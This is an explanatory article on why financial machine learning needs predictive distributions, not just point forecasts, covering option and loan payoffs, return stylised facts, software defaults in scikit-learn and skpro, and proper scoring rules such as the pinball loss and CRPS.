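# Point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts in financial machine learning

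## What a point forecast leaves out, and why prices depend on it

A point forecast is a single predicted number for an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's share price or next year's loss on a loan. It is usually the conditional mean, the average outcome given what the forecaster knows now. A predictive distribution uses the same knowledge to assign probabilities to all possible values of the quantity. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) express the difference in symbols in their survey of the field, *Beyond Point Forecasts*. A point model uses $Y_{1:T}$, everything observed up to now, to produce one estimate $\hat y_{T+h}$ of the value $h$ steps ahead. A probabilistic model estimates the whole distribution of that value, $p(y_{T+h} \mid Y_{1:T})$. The mean can be computed from this distribution, but the distribution can't be recovered from the mean alone.

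Investors, banks and researchers increasingly forecast with machine learning, which uses programs that learn relationships from past data. Michańków (2025), in *Forecasting Probability Distributions of Financial Returns with Deep Neural Networks*, observes that most deep-learning work in finance still focuses on point forecasts, although risk management needs more than an expected return.

Three summaries of a distribution are common in finance. A quantile is the value that the outcome falls below with a stated probability. If the 5% quantile of a daily return is −1.6%, the return should fall below −1.6% on about one day in twenty. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a quantile of the loss distribution, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a small stated probability, such as 1%, over a stated period. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases, such as the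 worst 2.5%.

The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international rulebook for banks, describes VaR as a "worst expected loss", which is easy to misread because losses can be much larger than VaR. For example, if a portfolio has 100 equally likely outcomes, and its five largest losses are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, with the next largest at 9, its 5% VaR is 9, since five outcomes in a hundred are worse than that. Its ES, the average of those five losses, is 12. If the five largest losses were instead 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, VaR would still be 9, but ES would rise to 30.

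### One mean, two option prices

Suppose a share costs 100 today and the interest rate is zero. If volatility is low, tomorrow's price will be 99 or 101 with equal probability. If volatility is high, it will be 90 or 110 with equal probability. The mean forecast is 100 in both cases.

A call option on either share gives the holder the right to buy it tomorrow at 100. On the calm share, the holder gains 1 if the price rises and lets the option lapse if it falls, so the average payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. On the wild share, the average is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. These averages are also the right prices, because each share already costs its mean, so the equal chances match the risk-neutral probabilities that traders use for pricing. The option on the wild share is therefore worth ten times the other, although the point forecasts are identical. Applying the payoff formula to the point forecast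 gives max(100 − 100, 0) = 0 for both shares, which undervalues both options.

The general rule is that the mean of a nonlinear payoff is not the payoff at the mean. With $X$ for the outcome and $f$ for the payoff,

$$E[f(X)] \neq f(E[X])$$

except in special cases. The two sides agree for every distribution only when the graph of $f$ is a straight line. When the graph bends upward, as a call option's does, the left side is at least as large as the right, a result known as Jensen's inequality. For a smooth payoff one can also see roughly how large the gap is. Near the mean $\mu$,

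$$f(X) \approx f(\mu) + f'(\mu)(X-\mu) + \tfrac12 f''(\mu)(X-\mu)^2 .$$

Averaging both sides removes the middle term, because $X-\mu$ averages to zero, and leaves a gap of about $\tfrac12 f''(\mu)$ times the variance between the average payoff and the payoff at the mean. A point forecast therefore misprices a payoff more when the payoff curves more or the outcome varies more. This approximation doesn't apply to the option, whose payoff has a kink, but when the buying price equals the mean, the option's average payoff is exactly half the average distance from the mean, $E[\max(X-\mu,0)] = \tfrac12 E|X-\mu|$. Average distances of 1 and 10 give the two prices above, 0.5 and 5.

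A mean and a standard deviation are still not enough, as a third share shows. It stays at 100 with probability ¾ and goes to 80 or 120 with probability ⅛ each. Its standard deviation is 10, the same as the wild share's.

| Tomorrow's price | Mean | Standard deviation | Right to buy at 100 | Right to buy at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 or 101, equal chances | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equal chances | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
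| 80 or 120 (⅛ each), otherwise 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The last two rows have the same mean and standard deviation but different prices for both options, and each row has the higher price for one of them. The price of a contract that pays only after a large move depends on the probability of such moves, which the mean and standard deviation do not determine.

The Basel terminology for bank regulation draws the same distinction between delta risk, the linear estimate of how an instrument's value changes with the market, and curvature risk, the additional potential loss on instruments with optionality.

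### Loans, premiums and loss limits

A loan has a curved payoff too, because the lender never gets back more than the borrower owes. On a loan of 100, a 2% chance of losing 60 and a 12% chance of losing 10 both give an expected loss of 1.2. But to survive the default, the lender needs 60 of capital in the first case and 10 in the second.

An insurance policy with a deductible $d$ (the part of the damage that the policyholder bears) pays $\max(X-d,0)$ on a loss $X$. Its expected cost is therefore $E[\max(X-d,0)]$, which *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) gives as the stop-loss premium. This is the option formula again, with the deductible in place of the buying price. A 1% chance of a 10,000 loss and a 10% chance of a 1,000 loss both average 100, but with a deductible of 1,000, the expected payout is 90 for the first and 0 for the second. The expected payout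 is the minimum premium. As *A decomposition of general premium principles into risk and deviation* (2020) notes, it includes no reward for bearing risk, so insurers usually add a safety loading.

A bank's loss limit concerns the tail of its profit distribution. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to calculate expected shortfall (ES) daily at the 97.5% level, and a forecast of average profit barely helps with this calculation.

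A mean is still enough for many decisions. The profit on a plain holding of shares is linear in the price, so the mean price determines the expected profit, and an investor who only wants to rank a thousand stocks by expected return needs just a mean for each. The mean is also enough for planning problems in which the loss from an error grows with its square, and for large pools of independent risks. An insurer with 100,000 of the rare-loss policies above, without deductibles, faces an average claim of 100 per policy with a standard deviation of only about 3, so its total bill should be within about 6% of the forecast in 19 years out of 20. This depends heavily on the risks being independent, and if one flood can damage thousands of the houses, the insurer has to consider the tail again.

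### What returns look like

How much the rest of the distribution matters depends on the data, and financial returns are difficult to model. A return is the relative change in a price over some period, and researchers usually use the difference in the logarithm of the price. Cont (2001), in *Empirical properties of asset returns*, listed eleven "stylised facts", which are regularities that recur across markets. Two later teams tested all eleven. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, used every reported trade in the thirty Dow Jones stocks over 103 trading days in 2018 and 2019, and found clear support for eight. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, used monthly series that start in 1871, daily and minute-by-minute data, and two cryptocurrencies. Four features from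 this literature matter most for forecasting.

Only a tiny part of the mean return is predictable, and past returns carry very little information about the direction of the next one. In the Dow stocks, the correlation between one-minute returns became hard to distinguish from noise after about eight minutes. Safari and colleagues found correlations consistent with zero in traditional markets at every frequency, though not in cryptocurrencies. Still, *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) reports a small but statistically significant correlation of 0.0577 between the signs of successive S&P 500 returns, which means that successive moves shared a direction about 53% of the time.

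The average return is also small. An index that gains 8% a year with a yearly standard deviation of 16% has a daily mean of about 0.03% and a daily standard deviation of about 1%. Michańków writes VaR as $-\mu - \sigma q_\alpha$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the forecast mean and standard deviation and $q_\alpha$ is the quantile of the standardised return, which is −2.33 at the 1% level for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The index's 1% VaR is then 2.30% of its value. Dropping the mean raises the VaR to 2.33%, while doubling the standard deviation instead raises it to 4.62%.

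Returns also have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves happen far more often than under a normal distribution. The usual measure is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, which is zero for a normal distribution. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a typical range of 3 to 10 for daily returns, and in the one-minute Dow data the values ran from 10 to over 1,000. Even an excess kurtosis of 3 makes extreme losses larger. With a Student's t distribution (a bell shape with heavier tails) at that level, the loss exceeded one day in twenty is 1.59 standard deviations, close to the 1.64 for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The loss exceeded one day in a thousand is 4.3 standard deviations for the t and 3.1 for the normal, a difference that a forecaster who checks only the 5% level would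 miss.

Kurtosis is itself an unreliable statistic here. Cont put the tail index $\alpha$ of most data sets between two and five, so the probability of a move larger than $x$ shrinks roughly like $x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is below 4, the true kurtosis is infinite and the sample figure depends on which crashes the sample includes. With $\alpha = 3$, doubling the size of a move makes it eight times rarer, whereas under a normal distribution, going from four standard deviations to eight makes it about fifty billion times rarer.

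Volatility, the size of typical moves, clusters in time. The review *Econophysics* (2009) quotes Benoit Mandelbrot's 1963 description: "large changes tend to be followed by large changes – of either sign". The absolute sizes of returns stay correlated for a long time, with a correlation that falls roughly as $l^{-\beta}$ in the lag $l$. Safari and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.38 for monthly, 0.45 for daily and 0.33 for one-minute data in traditional markets. At $\beta = 0.33$ the correlation at lag 100 is still about a fifth of its value at lag 1. Returns are therefore far from independent, even though they are close to uncorrelated. This clustering is useful for forecasting because the width of tomorrow's distribution is partly predictable even when its centre is not. A model that outputs only the mean omits this more predictable part.

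Clustering explains some of the fat tails. If half of days have a standard deviation of 0.5% and half have 1.5%, and each day's return is perfectly normal, the pooled returns have an excess kurtosis of about 1.9. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues divided each Dow return by the volatility of its own day and adjusted for the time of day, and the average excess kurtosis fell below 1 for periods of fifteen minutes or longer. But that volatility is known only after the day ends. Safari and colleagues adjusted for volatility using a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and squared return, and the tails remained heavy.

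Finally, markets alternate between long calm regimes and bursts of turbulence, and a distribution that fits one can be badly wrong in the other. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues counted how many of the largest 1% of one-minute moves fell in each half-hour. If such moves arrived at random at a steady rate, the variance of the count would roughly equal its mean, but in the thirty stocks it was between 2.6 and 4.7 times the mean. In the long series, Safari and colleagues found that volatility did not behave stably over the full period, so they fitted their models to shorter segments. They acknowledge that no standard quantitative test for this alternation exists, and their support for it rests on comparisons with simulated benchmark processes. For machine learning, the practical problem is a shortage of relevant data. According to the textbook chapter *Stylized facts*, daily histories can support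 statistically significant results only for models without too many parameters.

The evidence on asymmetry is less settled. Safari and colleagues studied mostly indices, currencies and commodities, and found the loss tail consistently heavier than the gain tail. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues studied five months of intraday data on the Dow stocks, and found no such pattern and no consistent tendency for falls to raise later volatility. The results could both be right, since the samples cover different assets and the first spans a much longer period. A forecaster would do better to estimate each asset's skew than to assume it.

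### A confidence interval for the mean is a different object

A predictive distribution describes where the outcome may fall, while a confidence interval for a mean describes how precise the estimate of the average outcome is. Both appear as a band around a forecast, and confusing them is expensive.

In *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025) write a stock's return above the risk-free rate as $y = g(x) + e$, where $g(x)$ is the expected return given the firm's characteristics $x$, and $e$ is everything else that moves the price. They estimate $g$ with a neural network and construct intervals around $g(x)$. They prove that the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the number of periods $T$ grows. The spread of $e$ does not shrink, however long the history.

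Suppose a portfolio's monthly return has a standard deviation of 4.5%, and an analyst estimates its mean from 480 months of data. The standard error of the mean is 4.5%/√480, or about 0.2%, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 0.4 percentage points to either side of the estimate. A 95% interval for next month's return extends about 8.8 percentage points to either side. If the analyst mistook the first interval for a range of likely returns, about 93% of monthly returns would fall outside it.

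Liao and colleagues use the narrow band to build portfolios for an investor who fears errors in the estimated mean and plans for the worst value inside the interval. Such an investor leaves out any stock whose expected return is too uncertain, and the resulting portfolios earned higher Sharpe ratios (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation) than benchmarks that ignored the uncertainty. The band is not enough to price an option or set a loss limit, because those depend on the spread of $e$, which a network trained only to estimate $g$ does not provide.

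## Why supervised learning came to predict one number

Supervised learning fits a model to past cases with known outcomes and then applies it to new cases. If the outcome is a category, such as default or repayment, the task is classification. If it is a quantity, such as a return, the task is regression. Most classifiers can give a probability for each category, while most regressors give a single number. This is mainly because of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. In *Probabilistic regression models*, Grisel (2025), a core contributor to the machine learning library scikit-learn, points out that the most common regression models, whether linear, tree-based or neural, minimise squared error and therefore estimate the conditional mean.

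### The mean minimises squared error

Let $Y$ be the outcome of a case with features $x$, let $c$ be the number that the model returns, and write $m$ for the conditional mean $E[Y \mid x]$. Adding and subtracting $m$ inside the square gives

$$(Y-c)^2 = (Y-m)^2 + 2(m-c)(Y-m) + (m-c)^2 .$$

Now average over the possible outcomes. The middle term vanishes, because $Y-m$ averages to zero, which leaves

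$$E[(Y-c)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + (m-c)^2 .$$

Only $c$ depends on the model, so the loss is smallest when $c = m$, and the remaining loss is the variance. This holds for any distribution with finite variance.

The last section described a share that goes to 90 or 110 with equal chances. A forecast of 100 has an expected squared error of 100, and a forecast of 105 has one of 125, which is 100 plus 5². For the share that goes to 99 or 101, the best forecast is also 100, with an expected squared error of 1. A perfectly flexible learner with unlimited data therefore returns 100 for both shares. A larger network or a longer history brings a model's forecast closer to 100, but the forecast still doesn't distinguish the two shares.

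The leftover loss contains information about spread, but only as an average over all cases. If half the cases are calm shares and half are wild ones, the perfect learner has a mean squared error of 50.5, with a square root of about 7.1. An analyst who uses 7.1 as the standard deviation for every share will be seven times too high for the calm ones and almost 30% too low for the wild ones.

Other losses have different optimal forecasts. The median minimises absolute error, and a chosen quantile minimises the pinball loss, which penalises misses on one side more heavily than on the other. A model trained to minimise either loss still returns a single number per case.

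Squared error is popular largely because it is convenient. Its derivative with respect to the forecast $c$ is $2(c-y)$, which is linear in $c$, so the best coefficients of a linear model can be found by solving one system of linear equations. Legendre published this method, least squares, in 1805, when people did such calculations by hand. It also does not require the modeller to choose a distribution.

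There is a sense, though, in which least squares does assume a distribution. Suppose a model returns a normal distribution with mean $c$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its log score, the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome $y$, is

$$-\log p(y) = \frac{(y-c)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \tfrac12 \log 2\pi .$$

If $\sigma$ is the same for every case, only the squared error depends on $c$, so minimising the log score is the same as least squares. A least-squares forecast of returns is therefore equivalent to a normal forecast with the same spread every day, which describes returns poorly because their volatility clusters. If the model may also vary $\sigma$ from case to case, minimising the log score trains it to forecast the spread as well, so at this level moving from a point forecast to a distribution requires only one extra output. Gressmann, Király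 and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, extend the familiar link between least squares and the normal distribution by matching other point losses with their own classes of probabilistic models, and they were surprised to find almost no earlier statement of the result.

Fat tails can also make the estimate of the mean less stable than the amount of data suggests. If the tail index of returns is below four, as Cont's range allows, the squared error has infinite variance, so a few crashes can dominate the average error that training tries to reduce.

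### Categories and quantities

For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean is the whole distribution. If a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, and the probability of default is $p$, then

$$E[Y \mid x] = 1 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = p .$$

A least-squares model of defaults estimates the entire predictive distribution, because the mean of a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. When the outcome is a return, the same loss yields only the mean of the distribution. If a problem has $K$ known categories, $K-1$ probabilities describe the whole distribution. Classifiers usually learn these probabilities by minimising the log score, which is smallest on average when the forecast probabilities are the true ones.

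Gressmann and colleagues use the example of a fair die. A good forecaster gives each face a probability of one sixth, and they compare requiring the forecaster to name a single face to making it "forget" how the result comes about. A least-squares regressor would predict 3.5, which is not a possible roll.

A return can take any value, so a complete forecast of it is a curve, the cumulative distribution $F(y \mid x)$ at every $y$. Software has to store this curve as a finite list of numbers. The modeller can assume a shape and forecast its parameters, forecast quantiles at a few chosen levels, divide the range into bins and forecast the probability of each, or draw simulated outcomes. Each option requires a choice (of shape, quantile levels, bin edges or number of draws) that someone using a classifier does not have to make.

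The most direct route is to turn the quantity into categories. In the notebook *quantile regression as classification*, Grisel divides the outcome's range into bins, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the bin (a random forest by default), and reads quantiles off the class probabilities. Suppose such a classifier returns these probabilities for tomorrow's return on an index:

| Return | Probability | Cumulative |
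|---|---|---|
| −6% to −2% | 4% | 4% |
| −2% to −0.5% | 21% | 25% |
| −0.5% to 0.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5% to 2% | 21% | 96% |
| 2% to 6% | 4% | 100% |

The lowest bin holds 4% of the probability and the next bin holds 21%, so the 5% quantile lies in the second bin, with 1% of the probability between it and the bin's lower edge. If probability is spread evenly within bins, the quantile is −2% + 1.5%/21, or about −1.93%. The 1% quantile lies a quarter of the way up the lowest bin, at −5%, but the same probabilities would have put it at −8% if the modeller had set the outer edge at −10%. The 1% VaR in this example therefore depends mostly on the modeller's choice of outer edge. Narrower bins in the tail would help only if there were data to fill them, and a thousand trading days, about four years, contain only about ten returns below the 1% quantile.

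A classifier's usual loss also ignores the order of the bins. If the return falls in the second bin, the loss depends only on how much probability the forecast put there, not on whether the rest went to a neighbouring bin or the most distant one. Binning is still a reasonable method, and some pretrained models use a version of it, but these problems show why "return the probabilities" is enough instruction for a classifier but not for a regressor.

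### One value per row

Software turned the habit into a convention. In scikit-learn, a user calls `fit` with a table of features and a column of outcomes, then calls `predict` with new rows and gets one value per row. Many classifiers also have a `predict_proba` method, which returns one column per class, but regressors have no general counterpart. Under scikit-learn's conventions, models should generally output a plain array of numbers, which suits class probabilities better than it suits a probability curve. The blog post *which sklearn models can be sampled from* searched the library for models that can generate random outcomes. The only regressor it found was the Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function itself as random.

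Users can still get more than a mean from some regressors. The Gaussian process and two Bayesian linear models can return a standard deviation alongside the mean. Several others can minimise the pinball loss, but this gets tedious because each quantile needs its own fitted model. Mindful Modeler's 2026 newsletter post *Regression should predict full distributions* recounts training three separate models with XGBoost, another popular library, to get the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of a water supply.

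Recent releases have fixed these features more than they have extended them. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (June 2026) corrected the variance forecasts of the two Bayesian linear models, which had not subtracted the training averages from new data before calculating the variance. Users would probably have noticed a comparable mistake in the mean much sooner, though one bug is weak evidence of neglect. In scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), still in development in November, every calibration change concerns classifiers, and regressors gain no new quantile or distribution output. That version also adds faster ways to fit Poisson and gamma regressions. These models minimise a loss derived from a full distribution, but `predict` returns only its mean.

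TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, is the clearest example of returning one number by convention. It computes a whole distribution for every row but returns the mean by default. Prior Labs' *predictive distribution* attributes this default to "scikit-learn compatibility".

Gressmann and colleagues propose a different interface, in which a model is any procedure that takes the features of a new case and returns a distribution for its outcome. Users compare models by their loss on unseen outcomes, regardless of how each model produced its forecast. A Bayesian model's prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data, becomes another setting to tune. Users can therefore compare a Bayesian model directly with a neural network or a heuristic. Existing criteria for choosing between statistical models, such as BIC and WAIC, work only for certain kinds of model.

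As a baseline, Gressmann and colleagues use the distribution of past outcomes, ignoring the features. They prove that probabilistic predictability and statistical dependence are equivalent, so the features can improve on this baseline exactly when they carry information about the outcome. This equivalence does not hold for point forecasts. Suppose, as in the last section, that all days have a mean return of zero, but half have a standard deviation of 0.5% and half have 1.5%, and that a feature reveals each morning which kind of day it is. The feature cannot improve a forecast of the mean, but it lets a forecaster replace a constant 1% VaR of about 3.1% with 1.2% on calm days and 3.5% on turbulent ones. A researcher who tests the feature only with squared error would discard it.

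They implemented these ideas in skpro, a Python library with an interface like scikit-learn's. Its regressors have separate methods for the full distribution, intervals, quantiles and the variance, and `predict` still returns the mean, so old code still works. Volunteers from the community behind sktime, a time-series library, maintain skpro and released version 2.16.0 in September 2026.

Much of skpro's usefulness comes from wrappers, which turn a point regressor into a probabilistic one. *Probabilistic supervised regression* lists several, which use resampling, multiple quantile models or conformal prediction (a way of turning a model's past errors into intervals). The simplest example fits a random forest to the mean and then a second model to the forest's squared errors. This works because, as derived above, least squares estimates the conditional mean of any target, and the conditional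 mean of the squared error is the variance. A forest's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data, so the estimated variance is too low unless the errors come from cases the forest did not see. A linear model of the squared errors can also return a negative variance unless the software prevents it. Getting a distribution from the mean and variance also requires choosing its shape, which matters most in the tail.

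Adoption of skpro seems modest. It had 278 GitHub stars at version 2.9.3, according to an undated snapshot by Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. Scikit-learn had tens of thousands at the time. Stars measure attention more than use, and the snapshot is several versions old. The maintainers still label all four parts of the library "maturing".

### What the leaderboards measure

Benchmarks give model builders little reason to look beyond the mean. The usual scores for regression are the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, and R²,

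$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the forecast for case $i$ and $\bar y$ is the average outcome. Both scores use only one number per case. A model that knows the exact distribution of every outcome ties with a model that knows only the means, and also with one that combines the right means with absurd tails.

Mindful Modeler cites TabArena, a popular leaderboard for tabular models, as a benchmark that evaluates only point estimates. TabArena ranks regressors by RMSE, although it scores multiclass classification by log loss, which requires probabilities. ScoringBench, a newer benchmark, ranks regressors by their full predicted distributions.

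The same preference is built into scikit-learn, where the default score for a regressor is normally R², even if the user trained it for another purpose. If outcomes are normal and a model returns their 5% quantile exactly, the forecast is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean and R² is 1 − (1 + 1.645²), or about −2.7. An R² that low would normally mean the model is far worse than guessing the average. The user has to know to request the pinball score instead.

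A similar default in classification is changing. The library's logistic regression with built-in tuning has so far chosen its settings by default using accuracy, the share of correct labels. From version 1.11 it will use the log loss, which scores predicted probabilities. The developers consider this a much better default because the model already minimises the log loss in training. Regression would be harder to change because a regressor that outputs only a mean has no probabilities to score, so a new default score would first require a new default output.

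It is hard to say how much leaderboards contribute to the habit. Squared error was the normal choice long before leaderboards existed, and their designers presumably picked scores that every existing model could compete on. Still, a team that works on improving its tail forecasts gains nothing in an RMSE ranking.

### Return prediction

In finance, the mean has also been the natural target because much of the research on return prediction aims only to rank stocks by expected return. Small improvements in the mean are worth money to an investor who can spread them over thousands of positions. But the mean explains very little of any one stock's return, so research that forecasts only the mean leaves nearly all of the risk undescribed. If a model explains 0.5% of the variance in monthly stock returns, which would be a good result, the standard deviation of the unexplained part is still $\sqrt{0.995}$,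 or 99.75%, of the original, so a stock with a monthly standard deviation of 10% has one of 9.975% after the forecast.

*Financial Time Series Uncertainty* (Eggen, Espe and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Journal of Economic Surveys*, reviews research that goes further by applying probabilistic artificial intelligence to financial time series. Most of this research was published recently. The models can measure both randomness in the data and uncertainty due to limited data or an imperfect model. These correspond roughly to the spread of outcomes and the uncertain estimate of the mean in the last section.

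Eggen and colleagues list weak financial interpretation of results and limited collaboration between disciplines among the field's main gaps. A bank can do little with a statistical score until somebody explains what it would mean for a portfolio or a risk limit. Researchers also seldom publish their code, and the reviewers suspect this is partly why so few studies build on earlier ones.

The field also lacks standard benchmarks and evaluation metrics. If one team tests a Bayesian network on a share index and reports RMSE, while another tests a different model on a cryptocurrency and reports interval coverage, the results would not show which model is better. Eggen and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support firm judgements about how well probabilistic models perform, and that their potential for financial decisions remains largely unused. The review covers only artificial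 intelligence, but econometricians had been forecasting variances with GARCH and related models since the 1980s.

### Missing methods and missing defaults

Several publications claim, in different forms, that machine learning has lacked standard methods for predictive distributions. Gressmann and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a suitable framework for building and validating probabilistic models was still an open question. Eggen and colleagues complain of missing benchmarks and metrics in finance. Besher and colleagues call the survey literature "surprisingly fragmented" and list unified software among the unsolved problems. According to Mindful Modeler, regression is stuck in a "point-based mindset".

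None of them denies that methods for predicting a distribution exist, and some of these methods are decades old. Koenker and Bassett published quantile regression in 1978. In 1994, Bishop introduced mixture density networks, neural networks that output the parameters of a blend of several distributions. Gressmann and colleagues acknowledge that most parts of their framework are old and that the novelty is mainly in combining them. The survey by Besher and colleagues covers ensembles, Bayesian models, parametric distributions, quantile regression, several kinds of generative model and conformal prediction. A practitioner who wants a predictive distribution has too many methods to choose from.

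Regression has lacked a default way to produce probabilistic forecasts. In late 2026, someone who trains a regressor with the usual loss, calls the usual prediction method and reports the usual score still gets only a conditional mean, with no indication that anything is missing. This is less true than it was in 2019, because skpro now offers a common interface for probabilistic regression and some pretrained models compute the distribution whether or not the user asks for it.

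Habit may not be the only obstacle to a new default. Besher and colleagues compared methods from across their survey under one protocol and found that no approach to uncertainty was best on every kind of task. The preferred model could also depend on whether they looked at calibration (whether forecast probabilities match observed frequencies), sharpness (how concentrated the forecasts are), point accuracy or computing time. These results are a reason not to wait for a single standard method. A standard interface can work without one because users can change the model behind it, but a standard benchmark requires people to agree on how to score a distribution.

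## Scoring rules for predictive distributions

A predictive distribution is hard to grade because the forecast is a curve and the outcome is one number. If a model gives a 5% chance of a loss of more than 2% tomorrow, neither a 3% loss nor a 1% gain proves it wrong. A useful forecast changes every day, so each distribution can be compared with only one outcome, whereas a forecast that never changed could be checked by counting how often such losses occurred.

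A scoring rule is a function $S(F,y)$ that assigns a penalty to the forecast distribution $F$ once the outcome $y$ is known. One day's penalty means little, but the average over many days can show which of two models forecasts better.

### Proper and improper rules

The penalty has to be chosen with care. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a crash tomorrow is 5%, and reports a probability $p$. An intuitive rule charges one minus the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected penalty is then

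$$0.05(1-p) + 0.95p = 0.05 + 0.9p ,$$

which is 0.095 for the honest report and 0.05 for a report of zero. Forecasters who want a good score will say that crashes never happen.

The Brier score fixes the rule by squaring the difference. The penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the crash comes and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is $0.05(1-p)^2 + 0.95p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.05$. The honest report of 0.05 has an expected penalty of 0.0475, compared with 0.05 for a report of zero. This difference is small and takes a long record to show up in practice.

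A rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. If $G$ is the distribution of the outcome, this means

$$E_{Y \sim G}[S(G,Y)] \le E_{Y \sim G}[S(F,Y)]$$

for every forecast $F$. The rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches the minimum. In their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The condition itself dates from 1956 and John McCarthy, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

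Strictly proper rules also serve as training losses. Minimising one over past cases estimates the conditional distribution, as minimising squared error estimates the conditional mean. However, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) point out in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the guarantee that honest forecasts score best on average formally covers only a forecaster who knows the true distribution. They show that hedging can help when the distribution shifts.

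### Log score, pinball loss and CRPS

The log score, $-\log f(y)$, depends only on the forecast's density $f$ at the outcome $y$. Differences between log scores are easy to interpret. If one model scores 2.3 lower than another, it gave the outcome about ten times the density. But the forecast must have a density, and the score is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero density. The binned forecast in the last section stopped at −6%, so a return of −7% would have made its average log score infinite, regardless of its other scores.

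The pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\alpha$,

$$L_\alpha(q,y) = (\mathbf 1\{y \le q\} - \alpha)(q-y),$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. Take a forecast of −2 for the 5% quantile of a return. An outcome of −5 costs 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and an outcome of +1 costs 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Both are three points from the forecast, but the miss below costs 19 times as much.

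To see why the quantile minimises this loss, raise $q$ slightly. The cost goes up at rate $1-\alpha$ if the outcome lies below $q$, which has probability $F(q)$, and goes down at rate $\alpha$ if it lies above. On average the loss changes at the rate

$$(1-\alpha)F(q) - \alpha(1-F(q)) = F(q) - \alpha ,$$

so it falls until $F(q) = \alpha$ and rises afterwards. At the 5% level, the high cost applies to one outcome in twenty and the low cost to the other nineteen, and the two balance.

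The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. It measures the squared distance between the forecast cumulative distribution and the outcome, which it treats as a step from zero to one at $y$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf 1\{y \le z\}\big)^2 dz .$$

At each threshold $z$, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most $z$. The CRPS is also the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, times two:

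$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau(q_\tau, y)\, d\tau .$$

The pinball loss at level $\tau$ is an integral over the thresholds $z$ between $q_\tau$ and $y$, where each threshold contributes $1-\tau$ if it is above $y$ and $\tau$ if it is below. A threshold above $y$ lies in that interval for all levels $\tau > F(z)$, and integrating its contribution over those levels gives $\tfrac12(1-F(z))^2$. A threshold below $y$ gives $\tfrac12 F(z)^2$ in the same way. These are half the integrand of the CRPS, so the CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels. With this factor of two, a forecast that puts all its probability on one number has a CRPS equal to its absolute error.

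There is a more convenient form for calculation. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'| .$$

For the share that goes to 90 or 110 with equal chances, a forecast of exactly 100 scores 10 at either outcome. A forecast of equal chances of 99 and 101 scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, and the correct forecast scores 10 − 5 = 5.

Because the CRPS is in the units of the outcome, an average over many assets depends mostly on the volatile ones. Researchers therefore often report a CRPS skill score, the percentage by which a model's CRPS is lower than a baseline's. Against the point forecast of 100, the correct distribution has a skill score of 50%. Its score would be lower against a better baseline, so a skill score can be interpreted only if the baseline is known.

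Researchers can use the same form to score a model that only produces simulations by replacing the expectations with averages over the simulated values. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) reports such scores from 1,000 simulated paths of returns. Its regime-switching model tied or beat every benchmark on average CRPS, but only independent draws from a single normal distribution did significantly worse. This is modest evidence, partly because the simulations were not updated as each day's return came in, so the scores provide little information about daily forecasting.

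### How much a missed tail costs

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, write $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$. The CRPS is then

$$\sigma\left[z(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. The table compares two forecasts with mean zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and one with 2.

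| Outcome | Log score, spread 1 | Log score, spread 2 | CRPS, spread 1 | CRPS, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 8.92 | 3.61 | 3.44 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 50.92 | 14.11 | 9.44 | 8.87 |

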